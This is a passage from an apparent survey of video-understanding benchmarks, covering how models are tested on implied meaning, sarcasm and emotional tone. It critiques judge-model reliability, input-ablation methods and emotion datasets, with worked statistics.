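In one clip, an animated artist turns the paper sideways on seeing the sitter, implying that the man is too wide for an upright portrait. MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open-weight model, wrote a long description of the shirts, the easel and the background without mentioning the turn, and scored 0. A person who named the turn in one sentence scored 8 out of 12. Eight is also the average for people across the whole collection:

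3.95 + 2.00 + 1.01 + 1.07 − 0.03 ≈ 8.0.

People score about 8 out of 12, losing about a point in each of the four categories, perhaps because short explanations leave little room to list evidence. A model that scores 5 is therefore only about 3 points below human performance, though it is 7 points below the maximum.

*ViMU* uses a similar rubric with a maximum score of 9, but its judge works from the question, the reference answer and a list of key points, apparently without the clip. If an answer includes a real detail from the video that the reference leaves out, such a judge may penalise the detail as invented.

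To validate their judge, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight Qwen3-Omni each grade the same 9,000 explanations, 1,000 from people and 1,000 from each of eight models. The two judges agreed moderately on which explanations were "aligned" (kappa of 0.44), with Gemini giving that label to 36.8% of them and Qwen3-Omni to 62.0%. Their rankings of the nine sources were more consistent, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean identical rankings) and the same three sources at the top.

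Rankings are safer because averaging over 1,000 clips smooths out erratic grades, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every answer from one model. MiniCPM-o-2.6 came last under Gemini but fourth under Qwen3-Omni. Its answers averaged 321 words, while no other source averaged more than 70. Qwen3-Omni tended to give longer answers higher marks, and Gemini tended to give them lower marks. Without MiniCPM-o-2.6, the correlation between the two rankings rises to about 0.93. Leaving out only the human answers, which both judges ranked first, lowers it to 0.57. With so few systems, the correlation depends heavily on which ones are included.

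The judges agreed least about whether an explanation used the right evidence. Their evidence scores correlated at only 0.09, compared with 0.52 for the main meaning. This is a problem because the evidence score is the part of the rubric meant to show whether an answer came from the video.

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, a point made in the subtitle of *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge: Why Inter-LLM Consensus Is Not Human Alignment* (2026). Wang and colleagues therefore had people compare 200 pairs of explanations and decide whether one was better, both were good or both were poor. Gemini's verdict matched the human one for 68% of pairs and Qwen3-Omni's for 41%. However, the human verdict was "both poor" for 138 pairs, so a judge that rejected every explanation would have matched 69%. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.41 for Gemini and 0.13 for Qwen3-Omni.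 Gemini's verdicts give some information about human judgments, but not enough to settle a dispute over one answer.

Varimalla and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade the evidence that models gave for their answers in *VideoNorms*, the test built on American and Chinese television shows. Experts checked whether 100 grades for each country followed the rubric, and faulted five of the American grades and six of the Chinese ones. But they could see each grade while judging it, so anchoring may have made them lenient. In the DrivelHub+ check, people gave their own verdicts. Comparing a gesture with a written reference is also easier than deciding whether someone understood a joke, so part of the difference between the two checks' results may be real.

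### Judges and labels from a tested family

A judge may favour answers from its own model family, meaning models from the same developer that share training data or design. After adjusting for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families, whereas Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found no such effect in three families, with differences of at most 0.035 standard deviations. The bias is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, a judge may rate its own text highly because the text is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that found same-family preference in rubric-based grading, so rubrics don't reliably prevent it.

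Hiding who wrote an answer helps reduce a model judge's bias towards its own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge selections of story constraints, which carry no writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer preferred their own. When a selection was labelled as the judge's own, its score went up whether or not the label was true. Explanations of videos are harder to disguise, because a judge might still recognise a familiar style without a name attached. Wang and colleagues could tell batches of human explanations from batches of model ones fairly well using only function words, punctuation and a few measures of structure.

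Wang and colleagues chose Gemini as their main judge because it belonged to none of the tested families, although Google also makes two of the tested models, both called Gemma 4. The second judge, Qwen3-Omni, is from the Qwen family, which supplied four of the eight tested systems. Excluding MiniCPM-o-2.6, the two judges' rankings differ only in that Gemini puts both Gemma models above the smallest Qwen model and Qwen3-Omni puts them below it. A preference for models from the judge's own family would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because Gemini scored the smaller Gemma only 0.05 points above the Qwen model.

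The model-written labels in *ViMU* carry a similar risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 drafted them, along with the open questions and reference answers, and OpenAI models took the top three places for open interpretation, though they may simply be better at it. The labels gave them no general advantage, since GPT-5.4-mini scored only 4.2% at identifying the rhetorical devices that GPT-5.4 had labelled. Li and Wang do not name the judge that graded the open answers, so readers can't tell whether it was also an OpenAI model. A second set of references written by people would show how much of the lead depends on shared phrasing or taste.

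### Taking the video away

The most direct test of whether a model uses the pictures is to remove them. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, replaced every frame with a black image, left the question unchanged, and calculated for each question q

VDG(q) = 1[correct with the video] − 1[correct with a black screen],

where each bracket counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The "visual dependency gap" is 1 if the model needed the video, −1 if the video misled it and 0 if the video made no difference. Averaged over a test, it is the accuracy gained from the pictures. Across 20 models, accuracy and this gain did not always go together. On VideoMME, Qwen2-VL scored 64.4% and InternVL2 60.3%, too close to separate reliably, but the two differed clearly when they saw only black.

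Models barely need the video to answer some types of question. In another test, MVBench, models correctly answered 86% of questions about scene transitions without seeing the video, because the questions described the transition. They correctly answered only 28% of questions about changes in an object's state.

Lee also shuffled the frames and found that, across 16 open-weight models, showing them in the right order added almost nothing to accuracy, while showing several different frames helped a lot. These tests cover actions and objects, but the method is also well suited to testing implied meaning. The joke in the Newton clip depends on the cartoon coming before the flying figure, so a model that explains the joke equally well from shuffled frames has probably not used the cut between the two.

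With social content, the speech usually matters more than the wording of the question. Varimalla and colleagues asked InternVL3.5, an open-weight model from 2025 with 8 billion parameters, whether the people in a 15-second clip followed or broke a stated norm. They ran it on the transcript alone, on eight silent frames alone, and on both.

The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. In the Chinese part of the test, 82.9% of the labels are "adherence". A model that always gives that answer is right 82.9% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.829 / (1 + 0.829) = 0.907 for adherence and 0 for violations, which average to a macro F1 of 45.3 out of 100. On the American clips, where 63.7% of the labels are "adherence", the same strategy scores 38.9.

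| Input to InternVL3.5 | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 ± 5.5 | 42.5 ± 6.0 |
| Frames only | 55.6 ± 5.9 | 61.5 ± 6.0 |
| Frames and transcript | 71.5 ± 5.4 | 56.4 ± 6.0 |
| Always "adherence" | 38.9 | 45.3 |

Varimalla and colleagues conclude that the best performance requires video, and report that its benefit over the transcript is statistically significant in both countries. The evidence is strong for the Chinese clips, where the model using only the transcript did no better than it would have by always answering "adherence" or by tossing a coin, which would score about 44. On the American clips, the gain from adding frames to the transcript is small even if it is real, at 2.1 points, or roughly six answers out of 273.

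The paper offers two explanations for the contrast and calls them speculative. The first is that speech recognition works less well for Chinese. The second is based on the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between "low-context" cultures such as the United States, where people put most of their meaning into words, and "high-context" cultures such as China, where gesture, gaze and posture carry more of it. Hall's theory could explain why the frames help more in China, but not why the score falls by five points when the transcript is added to them. Bad transcripts would account for both, although the fall is within the margins of error and may be noise. Running the model again on transcripts corrected by hand would be an easy way to separate the two explanations. A third possibility is that the difference comes from the choice of shows, since there are only four per country and one comedy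 that relies on physical humour could shift the result.

Familiarity with the shows may also have raised the American transcript score. The clips come from *Friends*, *The Office*, *Suits* and *The Big Bang Theory*, which people have discussed at length online. A model trained on those discussions might recognise a scene from two lines of dialogue, even with a black screen, and recall how the characters behaved. Varimalla and colleagues acknowledge that the shows may have been in the training data but think this is unlikely to matter. They argue that the task needs detailed reasoning about a particular 15 seconds, and that earlier research found familiarity did not replace such reasoning. Their argument is plausible for minor scenes but less so for famous ones.

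GPT-5 also graded the gestures and expressions that the model described as evidence for its correct answers, on a scale from 1 (captured nothing) to 5. On the American clips, the model averaged 1.79 when it could see no gestures and 2.20 with frames and transcript, so much of its apparent skill in reading body language was guesswork that matched the reference. On the Chinese clips, the scores were 1.17 and 2.61, so the descriptions depended much more on the pictures.

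For DrivelHub+, Wang and colleagues converted each clip into text, using one program to transcribe the speech and another to read the words on the screen in 12 frames. Given only this text, Qwen3-Omni produced aligned explanations for 44.1% of the clips. Given the video and its sound, the same model reached 56.5%, so pictures, music and voice together added about 12 points. The best score from the full clips, 61.4%, came from Qwen3-Omni in a mode that reasons at length before answering, which makes it a less fair comparison with the text-only result. The text-only figure might be somewhat higher with better transcription, since the transcription program produced words for 54 of the 138 clips annotated as having no speech, often a stock phrase such as "Thank you for watching".

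Results varied widely around the average from clip to clip. Annotators had recorded which parts of each video were needed to understand its point. On the 650 clips that depended on sound, mostly speech, the text-only system earned 86% of the full model's rubric points. On the 37 that needed both the on-screen text and the picture, it earned 28%. All eight full models also did worse on clips that needed the picture, although people explained those clips as well as the rest. Researchers testing whether a model can interpret what it sees should report these clips separately, because a model can interpret most of the others from a transcript.

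Removing an input shows whether a model can answer correctly without it, but not which input the model follows when they conflict. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested models on emotional clips whose words point to the wrong answer. Models often answered correctly from the muted video, then incorrectly once they received the transcript. With their usual inputs, they answered correctly on 5.5% to 32.7% of these clips, compared with 89.6% to 99.3% of clips whose words pointed to the right answer. The researchers selected the misleading clips, so the low scores do not represent performance on ordinary video. *EmoMM* (2026), which also tests emotion recognition with conflicting or missing inputs, reports what it calls "Video Contribution Collapse".

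Models can, however, get a good deal from the pictures when the words don't contradict them. In *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025), models scored 55.6% with video alone, 54.8% with text alone, and higher with both. Sarcasm and irony often depend on a contradiction between words and pictures, so a high average on ordinary clips is weak evidence that a model can handle them.

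### Asking the model for its evidence

*ViMU*'s evidence question tests whether a model can identify the evidence for its interpretation of a video. Under the partial-credit rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest of 16 models from 2024 to 2026, with 67.8%. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 60.3%, and GPT-4.1-nano scored lowest, with 22.3%.

Most models selected too little evidence. Omissions were more common than unsupported additions, and the most cautious model was among the weakest. Li and Wang also counted how often models selected two kinds of evidence together. Every pair appeared less often in the models' selections than in the answer key, and the shortfall was largest for editing with frames and editing with visible text. For instance, a model might notice the caption in the stage-show clip without recognising that somebody had added the dog to change what the pose means.

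The instructions probably caused some of these omissions, because they told models to "be conservative" and select only what the video clearly supported. The scoring rule rewards the same caution. Suppose a model is certain of k options and thinks that one more has probability p of being correct. Leaving it out earns k / |G|, while including it earns p(k + 1) / |G| on average, so adding it pays only if

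p > k / (k + 1).

When two options are certain, the model should add a third only if its confidence in that option is above 67%. When three are certain, the threshold for adding a fourth is 75%. Asking the same questions without the cautious wording and scoring the answers with F1 would show how many omissions remain.

The models may also do poorly on editing because the evenly spaced frames they receive can miss the cut. Their answers on the pairs that involved audio were close to the key, but this is weak evidence that they can interpret sound. They received a transcript instead of the audio, and GPT-5.4 had also used frames and a transcript to write the first labels.

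Naming the right evidence does not prove that the model used it. Memes usually combine images and text, so "frames and visible text" is a good guess even when the model has not understood the clip. Li and Wang report no score for always giving such an answer, for people, or for a model that receives only the transcript. A stronger test would remove the evidence that the model named. If the model attributes a clip's irony to a caption but gives the same reading after researchers blur the caption, the caption did not produce the answer.

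### A checklist for testing a model

Someone testing a model on their own videos could run these checks in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Calculate the score for always giving the commonest answer, using the same measure as for the model.
2. Run the model on the question alone, then on the transcript and on-screen text. Repeat this whenever the model changes, because newer models guess better.
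3. Ask people who did not write the key to answer the same questions. Show some of them the full video and others only the frames and transcript that the model receives. If the second group does worse, the preparation of the video has removed something they needed.
4. Check for familiar footage by asking the model to name the show or meme and say what happens next. Then compare its scores on clips published after its training data ends.
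5. Have a second judge from a different developer grade the free-text answers with the authors' names hidden, and compare both judges with human grades on a few hundred of them. One full set of 9,000 grades for DrivelHub+ cost about $24 at Gemini's list prices, so the human grading is likely to be the main expense.

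## Recognising emotional tone

Emotional tone is a property of a whole video, but in most emotion tests the model has to identify how one person feels in a clip of a few seconds. In some it has to predict what a viewer would feel, and only a few cover the mood of a scene. If a documentary plays ominous music under a smiling interviewee, the correct answer in most of these tests would be "happy", so their scores are indirect evidence of how well models recognise tone.

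### Naming an emotion in a short clip

*EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 13 existing tasks into three levels, with 5,646 questions on clips that average about seven seconds. Level one covers plain signals of emotion in speech, song and opinion videos. Level two covers conversations, and level three covers humour, sarcasm and the reason an audience laughed. The table below gives scores as percentages. Its newest models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

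| Level | Guessing | Qwen3-VL-8B (no sound) | GPT-5.2 (no sound) | Gemini-3.0-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: basic recognition | 23.1 | 57.8 | 65.0 | 69.3 |
| Two: conversation | 19.8 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 |
| Three: humour, sarcasm, laughter | 33.3 | 67.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Average | 25.4 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 70.5 |

Every model in the table scores highest on level three, which is supposed to be the hardest. This is probably because the words provide much of the information needed to answer. The humour questions, for example, give the model the punchline and the sentences before it as text. Easier guessing does not explain the result, because Gemini-3.0-Pro still scores highest on level three when guessing is accounted for. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect score, it gets about 60, 53 and 70 on the three levels.

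The voice matters more when the question contains no words. In one level-one task, actors speak a line and the model picks one of eight labels (neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised or disgusted). Gemini-3.0-Pro labelled 72.1% of the 500 clips correctly, compared with 59.4% for GPT-5.2, which received the frames without audio. Qwen2-Audio, a small open-weight model that cannot process images, scored 71.7%. Giving a model only frames may omit the best evidence of emotion.

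Hu and colleagues write that models remain well below human performance, but they publish no human score. Their method of choosing clips allows a rough estimate. Three graduate students labelled every clip, and a clip stayed in the test only if their majority label matched the original one. Their majority vote would therefore score 100%. If a majority means at least two of the three, the students' individual scores would average between 67% and 100%. Gemini-3.0-Pro scored 69.3% on level one, just inside that range, so the gap between the model and one careful viewer could be large or almost nothing.

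The same filter removed clips on which people disagree, which makes the test easier than ordinary footage. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) did not filter clips in this way. It took 6,500 clips from the test portions of 12 public collections and set eight tasks, including recognition in laboratory recordings, recognition under noise, and choosing several emotions at once. The best of 20 models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, named the right emotion 39.3% of the time, and the average was 29.4%. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 62.3% on *EmoBench-M* but 36.3% on *MME-Emotion*. Part of the difference comes from sound, which it received only in *EmoBench-M*, and part from the choice of clips, tasks and labels. Either score therefore reflects the test more than the model's general accuracy at recognising emotion.

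Models often mistake one emotion for a similar one. In one *MME-Emotion* clip of a frightened person, Video-LLaMA2 missed the small changes in the face and answered "neutral". Qwen2.5-Omni narrowed the choice to surprise or fear, then chose surprise. On *EmoBench-M*, Gemini-3.0-Pro confused fear with sadness, and calm with happiness or neutrality.

Asking a model the same question several times does not improve its accuracy much. When Hu and colleagues ran Gemini-2.0-Flash five times and took its most frequent answer, the score on each level changed by less than one point. Most of its errors must therefore be misreadings that it repeats from run to run.

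### Following emotion through a conversation

In conversation, the same line can express different emotions. Many tests use *MELD*, a dataset that Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2018) made from about 13,000 utterances in the American sitcom *Friends*. In one *EmoBench-M* question drawn from it, a character says "Who told you that?" and the model chooses among seven emotions. The words could express surprise, anger or fear, so the answer depends on the delivery or on what happened before. Gemini-3.0-Pro got about 54% of the *MELD* questions right, compared with roughly 80% on Mandarin clips where it only had to choose between positive, negative and neutral.

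Another task asks for both the speaker's emotion and the intent behind the line, such as questioning, agreeing or consoling. No model reached 20%, but the scoring is strict. The published score for random guessing implies that a model must get both labels right, and with seven emotions and eight intents, a random guess succeeds once in 56 tries. A model that got the emotion right half the time and the intent 30% of the time would score about 15% if the two were independent. Gemini-3.0-Pro had particular trouble with surprise, encouragement and consolation, all of which depend on context.

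*LongEmo* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on whole scenes rather than single lines. Its benchmark, LongEmoBench, has 1,417 questions about scenes averaging 1.3 minutes and 558 about videos averaging about 20 minutes. The footage includes sitcoms, vlogs, reality shows and live broadcasts. One person wrote each question, two others checked it, and the team dropped any question they could not agree on.

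The "contextual emotion" task is the closest of these tests to emotional tone, because it asks for a person's lasting state or the mood that a group shares. Models answer with labels from a list of 26 and receive an F1 score, so naming only some of the right emotions earns partial credit. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 59.1 out of 100 on this task and 57.9 on transitions, where it had to name the emotions before and after a change. The best open-weight model on transitions, Qwen3-Omni-30B, scored 38.6. These scores are good enough for sorting a large collection of scenes by mood, but too low to rely on the label of any particular scene.

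### Predicting what viewers feel and when it changes

The emotions a video evokes in viewers need separate labels from those its characters show, since an audience may laugh at a terrified character. *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAR, a dataset of 15,087 videos that average 14.3 seconds. It divides the videos into 36,908 segments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions that a viewer might feel, such as awe, craving or empathic pain. A model has to find where the viewer's emotion changes, name the emotion in each segment and explain it.

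A label counts as correct only if the model also gets the timing roughly right. The measure is the overlap between the predicted segment and the reference segment, divided by the total time that the two cover together:

IoU = overlap / union.

In one video, a person on a tree branch grabs a rope, swings down and crashes into mud. DAR-R1, a model that the researchers trained for the task, predicted interest, then surprise, then empathic pain from 2.5 seconds to the end at 8.2 seconds, and they judged this correct. Qwen2.5-VL-3B identified the jump but labelled the moments after it "Relief", then labelled the stretch from 4.2 to 8.2 seconds "Aesthetic Appreciation" because of the lush forest. That stretch overlaps the painful one for 4.0 of the 5.7 seconds they cover together, an IoU of 0.70, so its timing would have passed the 0.5 threshold even though the label was based on the scenery and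 ignored the accident.

Among general models, Qwen3-VL-4B had the highest emotion accuracy, 17.9%. DAR-R1 reached 28.6%, up from 15.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model it started from. The comparison includes no closed models, so it doesn't indicate how well the strongest systems would do.

These low scores also do not measure how far the models are from real viewers, because no viewer reported when their feelings changed. An older collection supplied viewers' reactions to each video as a whole. Gemini-2.5-Pro then proposed segment boundaries, and software moved them to nearby cuts. Qwen3-VL chose an emotion for each segment, starting from the top three reactions to the whole video, and wrote a reason for it. Two other models checked the result. Qwen models did best among the general systems, which may be because they are more skilled or because they share tendencies with the model that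 wrote the labels.

Asking a few dozen people to mark changes in their own feelings as they watch would give much more reliable reference answers, at least for a sample of videos. Their reactions would need to be separated by audience, because language groups differed widely in their reactions to the pictures in *ArtECulture*.

### Explaining the cause

Models are better at explaining why someone feels an emotion than at following how it develops. On the LongEmoBench scenes, Gemini-3-Flash earned 87.6% of the available points for explaining causes and 63.4% for describing an emotion that passes through several stages. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded both kinds of answer against written rubrics, and its grades correlated with human ones at 0.87 on a sample. The 57.9 for transitions comes from matching labels, so it is not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that finding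 a cause is mostly factual reasoning. If a character cries after reading a letter, a model can name the letter as the likely cause without judging whether the tears come from grief or relief.

Long videos are harder because the cause of an emotion may lie many scenes back. Four models designed for long videos scored between 7.7% and 22.4% on questions about 20-minute videos. WorldMM, an agent that keeps a memory of earlier events, scored 45.5%, and Zhang and colleagues' own system, LongEmo, scored 60.2%.

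LongEmo works through the video in segments. For each event, it stores a short summary, what each person seems to feel and why, and the supporting faces, voices and dialogue. When a later segment continues an event, the system can add a new emotion, as when anxiety gives way to relief, or correct an old one, as when a smile recorded as happy turns out to have hidden disappointment. It then links each event to earlier ones that involve the same people or help explain it. To answer a question, it retrieves a chain of linked events, reads their summaries in order, and goes back to the footage only for the turning points.

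The memory accounts for much of the gain. The score fell to 51.6% when the researchers replaced the event records with descriptions of fixed-length stretches, and to 57.6% when they kept the records but did not follow the links. LongEmo still had trouble finding all the relevant evidence and combining several emotional stages into one answer, and its performance dropped as the number of stages grew. It scored lowest, at 49.1%, on comparing intensity, such as finding the moment of greatest tension. An editor looking for the emotional peak of an episode would need to check the model's choice.

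### Fluent reasons for wrong labels

A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a model has named the right emotion. In *MME-Emotion*, GPT-4o had the highest score for reasoning, 79.8%, but named the right emotion only 27.8% of the time. The scores can differ this much because Zhang and colleagues split each answer into steps and graded each step separately. For example, a model might correctly observe that a woman's eyes widen, she steps back and someone has just entered, then conclude that she is happy. It would get 100% for reasoning and 0% for recognition.

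The test's headline figure averages the two scores, so a model can gain points for a well-worded answer that names the wrong emotion. Gemini-2.0-Flash named the emotion correctly more often than GPT-4o (36.3% of the time), but its average is lower, at 48.1 against 53.8. HumanOmni, which replies with little more than a label, was right 36.0% of the time but averages 18.1. The recognition score alone is a better guide for anyone who needs the label.

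GPT-4o was also the judge, so it graded its own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compared its grades with those of five experts on 373 steps and found close agreement, with a kappa of 0.86. That makes the grades fairly trustworthy on average, but it doesn't rule out some favouritism towards GPT-4o's own answers. Later results may not be comparable, because *MER-R1* (2026) could no longer use the original judge and replaced it with a small Gemini model.

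Training can encourage fluent explanations without making them more accurate. DAR-R1's reward for explanations depends only on their length and on avoiding repetition. An explanation of 120 words earns the full amount, and one of 80 words earns about 37% of it. Separate rewards cover the label and the timing. Five experts gave DAR-R1's explanations of 100 videos an average of 4.2 on a five-point scale, while its emotion accuracy on the whole test was 28.6%. Some of the labels marked wrong may be reasonable readings that the answer key lacks. Even so, a user who judged the model by its explanations would think its labels far more reliable than they are.

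Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* that such reasoning often looks coherent without being faithful, because models fill in a familiar template instead of working out the cause. Accuracy scores on *EmoBench-M* fit that view. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering averaged 53.9%, against 60.1% for the ordinary version, and Gemini-2.0-Flash also did slightly worse in its thinking mode. *MME-Emotion* reports the opposite, with better performance accompanying more reasoning steps. But its performance measure includes the reasoning score, on which a model that gives only a label can earn little.

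### Invented cues

Models also report smiles, tones of voice and gestures that are not in the video. *EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of yes-or-no questions, one containing a true description and the other an invented one. A model earns a point only if it accepts the true description and rejects the invented one, so random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover errors such as naming the wrong emotion, exaggerating its strength, inventing or missing a cue, and drawing the wrong conclusion from correct cues.

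Some of the test's 2,742 questions only check textbook knowledge of psychology, and models do well on those. On the questions about actual text, images, audio and video, Gemini-2.5-Flash got 33.4% of the pairs right, accepting 62% of the true descriptions and 38% of the invented ones. Emotion-LLaMA, an open-weight model trained for emotion, accepted 77% of the true descriptions and 78% of the invented ones, so its answers barely depended on whether a description was true.

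Xing and colleagues tried a remedy in which the model first lists the relevant cues, then predicts, explains its prediction and predicts again. Gemini-2.5-Flash rose to 37.8% and Emotion-LLaMA to 26.0%, but much of the change was a general shift towards answering "no". With the remedy, Emotion-LLaMA accepted only 46% of the true descriptions and still accepted 37% of the invented ones. *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that, in free-text answers, this remedy and another one reduced invented sounds but substantially increased invented expressions and actions. It is safer to ask an open question, such as what the voice sounds like, and then check the cues in the answer against the clip.

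### What emotion training adds

The survey *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that general models often do worse on emotion than on other tasks with pictures and sound. An obvious remedy is to train a model on emotional footage. The original Emotion-LLaMA and AffectGPT are two well-known attempts, and the table compares their scores with those of general models.

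| Test | Emotion-LLaMA | AffectGPT | A strong open-weight general model | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EmoBench-M*, average | 40.6 | 43.9 | 60.1 (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 70.5 (Gemini-3.0-Pro) |
| *MME-Emotion*, recognition | 25.1 | 11.9 | 34.1 (Qwen2-Audio) | 39.3 (Gemini-2.5-Pro) |
| DAR, emotion accuracy | 2.1 | 5.8 | 17.9 (Qwen3-VL-4B) | none |
| LongEmoBench, scenes | 15.0 | 15.3 | 46.8 (Qwen3-Omni-30B) | 64.8 (Gemini-3-Flash) |

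The emotion-trained models do well mostly on familiar material. Emotion-LLaMA was trained on data derived from MER2023, a collection of film and television clips. It scored 62.0% on the *EmoBench-M* task that uses MER2023, close to Gemini-2.0-Flash's 64.2%. But it scored only 23.0%, worse than guessing, when classifying YouTube opinion videos as positive, negative or neutral. AffectGPT scored 77.6% on those same videos, and Hu and colleagues attribute its successes to the similarity between the test clips and its training data. On humour, AffectGPT scored 18.5%, where guessing would give 50%. These below-chance scores suggest that narrow training also damaged the models' ability to follow unfamiliar instructions, and that not all of their failures come from misreading emotion.

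In *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to fix weaknesses in the first Emotion-LLaMA, which depended on separate software to find faces and squeezed the audio or video features into single tokens, losing changes over time. Version 2 finds the relevant parts of the picture itself and keeps a sequence of visual and sound tokens. It learns to name emotions before it learns to explain them. Its training data, MMEVerse, merges 12 collections with about 129,000 clips, for which three other AI models wrote new descriptions.

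Peng and colleagues report that version 2 beats open-weight models such as Qwen2.5-Omni and AffectGPT and generalises better than before. However, one of its two main tests uses the validation and test portions of the same 12 collections that supplied the training clips. The test clips are new to the model, but they often share shows, recording conditions and labelling practices with the training clips. *MME-Emotion* would not be a very independent check, because 11 of its 12 sources are also in MMEVerse. LongEmoBench would be a better one, because its vlogs and live broadcasts look less like the training data. Until version 2 does well on such footage, it would be safer for buyers to treat its lead as a lead on familiar collections.

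### Acted scenes and ordinary footage

Most of this footage is acted. Peng and colleagues' source descriptions and clip counts indicate that about 57% of the clips in MMEVerse come from films or television series, and that clips of actors in a laboratory bring the acted share to about 65%. Most of the rest shows people giving opinions on YouTube or comes from wearable cameras. The term "in the wild" can be misleading, since DFEW, a collection of facial expressions described that way, consists of film clips.

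A model that has learned from performances may miss emotions that people show only slightly. Actors try to make emotions clear to the audience, with help from the direction, camerawork and script. People in a meeting or a family video are not trying to do this, and may be hiding what they feel. Earlier research found that the expected facial expressions appear in only a minority of real emotional episodes.

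A model may also see too many strong emotions, because drama contains more of them than daily life does. Suppose a model detects 80% of angry clips and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a test where one clip in seven is angry, about 73% of its anger labels are right. In office recordings where one clip in a hundred is angry, the figure falls to 14% for the same model. *EmoBench-M* makes its tests more balanced by discarding clips from the most common category when a task has more than 500 clips. This is sensible for comparing models, but it makes the tests less like the footage most users have.

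Collections from outside the English-speaking world add more variety in language than in situations. *M3ED* (2022) contains 990 Chinese dialogues from 56 television series. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the Mandarin dialogues in *EmotionDialogCN* as spontaneous, but 119 professional actors performed them. The collection does correct drama's unrealistic mix of emotions. By the researchers' own measure, its mix deviates from real-life statistics by 0.64, compared with 5.65 for earlier datasets. However, a realistic mix doesn't show whether actors express each emotion as other people do.

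Akan Cinematic Emotions, a dataset that Sasu, Wu and colleagues published in 2025, covers Akan, a language spoken mainly in Ghana. The survey *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2025) describes it as 385 dialogues with 6,162 utterances from 21 films. The dataset also labels the words that speakers emphasise vocally, the first such labels in an emotion dataset for an African language. Akan is tonal, so pitch helps to distinguish words as well as to convey feeling. A model that has learned from English to treat a jump in pitch as excitement could mistake an ordinary word for an emotional one, and researchers can use the labels to look for that error. A good score would be evidence that a model can recognise emotion in films from another language and film industry, but not that it can do so in unscripted video, such as a quarrel filmed on a phone.

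## Explaining implied meaning

A model may recognise that a video is mocking without knowing what it mocks. To explain irony, satire, an allusion or a criticism, it has to notice the decisive cue, know what the cue refers to, combine the two, and infer why the maker put them together. Song and colleagues treat the cue as the foundation, because a model that misses or misperceives it can get all the later reasoning wrong.

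### From cue to intention

In one animation from DrivelHub+, the collection of apparently nonsensical videos, an artist turns the paper sideways. Understanding it requires all four steps. The cue is that the artist turns the paper as soon as the sitter comes into view. The reference is the convention that artists usually draw a single person on an upright sheet and keep the wide format for landscapes. Together they suggest that the artist has looked at this man and decided he won't fit. The maker intends a joke about the man's width.

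A literal answer can leave out the cue that carries the implied meaning, or include it without explaining it. MiniCPM-o-2.6 described the scene at length but didn't mention that the artist turns the paper. An answer such as "the artist turns the paper and starts to draw" would include that cue but still not explain why it is funny.

None of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues tested mentioned the turn. The strongest, Qwen3-Omni in its reasoning mode, wrote a short, fluent explanation in which the sitter dislikes the finished picture. That fits the end of the clip, where the sitter does look annoyed, but the model inferred an intention without the turn, which is the cue the joke depends on.

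Other clips are difficult because the joke depends on more than the literal words. In one, Warren Buffett tests a microphone at a business school by counting in millions. The words are easy to transcribe, but getting the joke requires knowing that Buffett is very rich and that most people test a microphone with "one, two". In another, a man dances happily out of a toilet, with on-screen text about girls asking him out. The viewer has to realise that the girls were asking him to leave the women's toilet.

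Because all four steps have to succeed, a model that is fairly reliable at each one can still fail often overall. If it managed each step 90% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would explain only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of clips correctly.

### How often models get the point

On DrivelHub+ as a whole, Qwen3-Omni in its reasoning mode came close to that figure, with 61.4% of its explanations judged aligned. The best of the smaller models, EchoInk-R1, reached 32.8%, and MiniCPM-o-2.6 reached only 6.1%. Wang and colleagues tested only open models that accept sound, because closed systems may use hidden tools or change without notice. The results therefore don't show how well the best commercial models would do.

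The human baseline was 99.7%, but Wang and colleagues don't say who wrote it or under what conditions. Their analysis of writing style covers two sets of human texts, so the baseline is probably a second set of explanations that the judge compared with the agreed ones. If its writers belonged to the team of five who had already discussed every clip, the figure shows how well people agree after settling the meaning together. A viewer who had never discussed the clips would probably score lower, and the gap between people and the best model would then be smaller than 38 points.

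Qwen3-Omni averaged 5.36 out of 12 on the rubric, 2.64 points below people. About 1.07 points of that gap came from the main meaning, 0.36 from explaining how the clip conveys it, and 1.12 from larger deductions for invented claims, literal description and vagueness. Scores for the emotional or social implication were almost equal, at 1.01 for people and 0.94 for the model. This could mean that Qwen3-Omni identifies the implication more reliably than the main meaning, although the judge gave most systems similar marks on that item.

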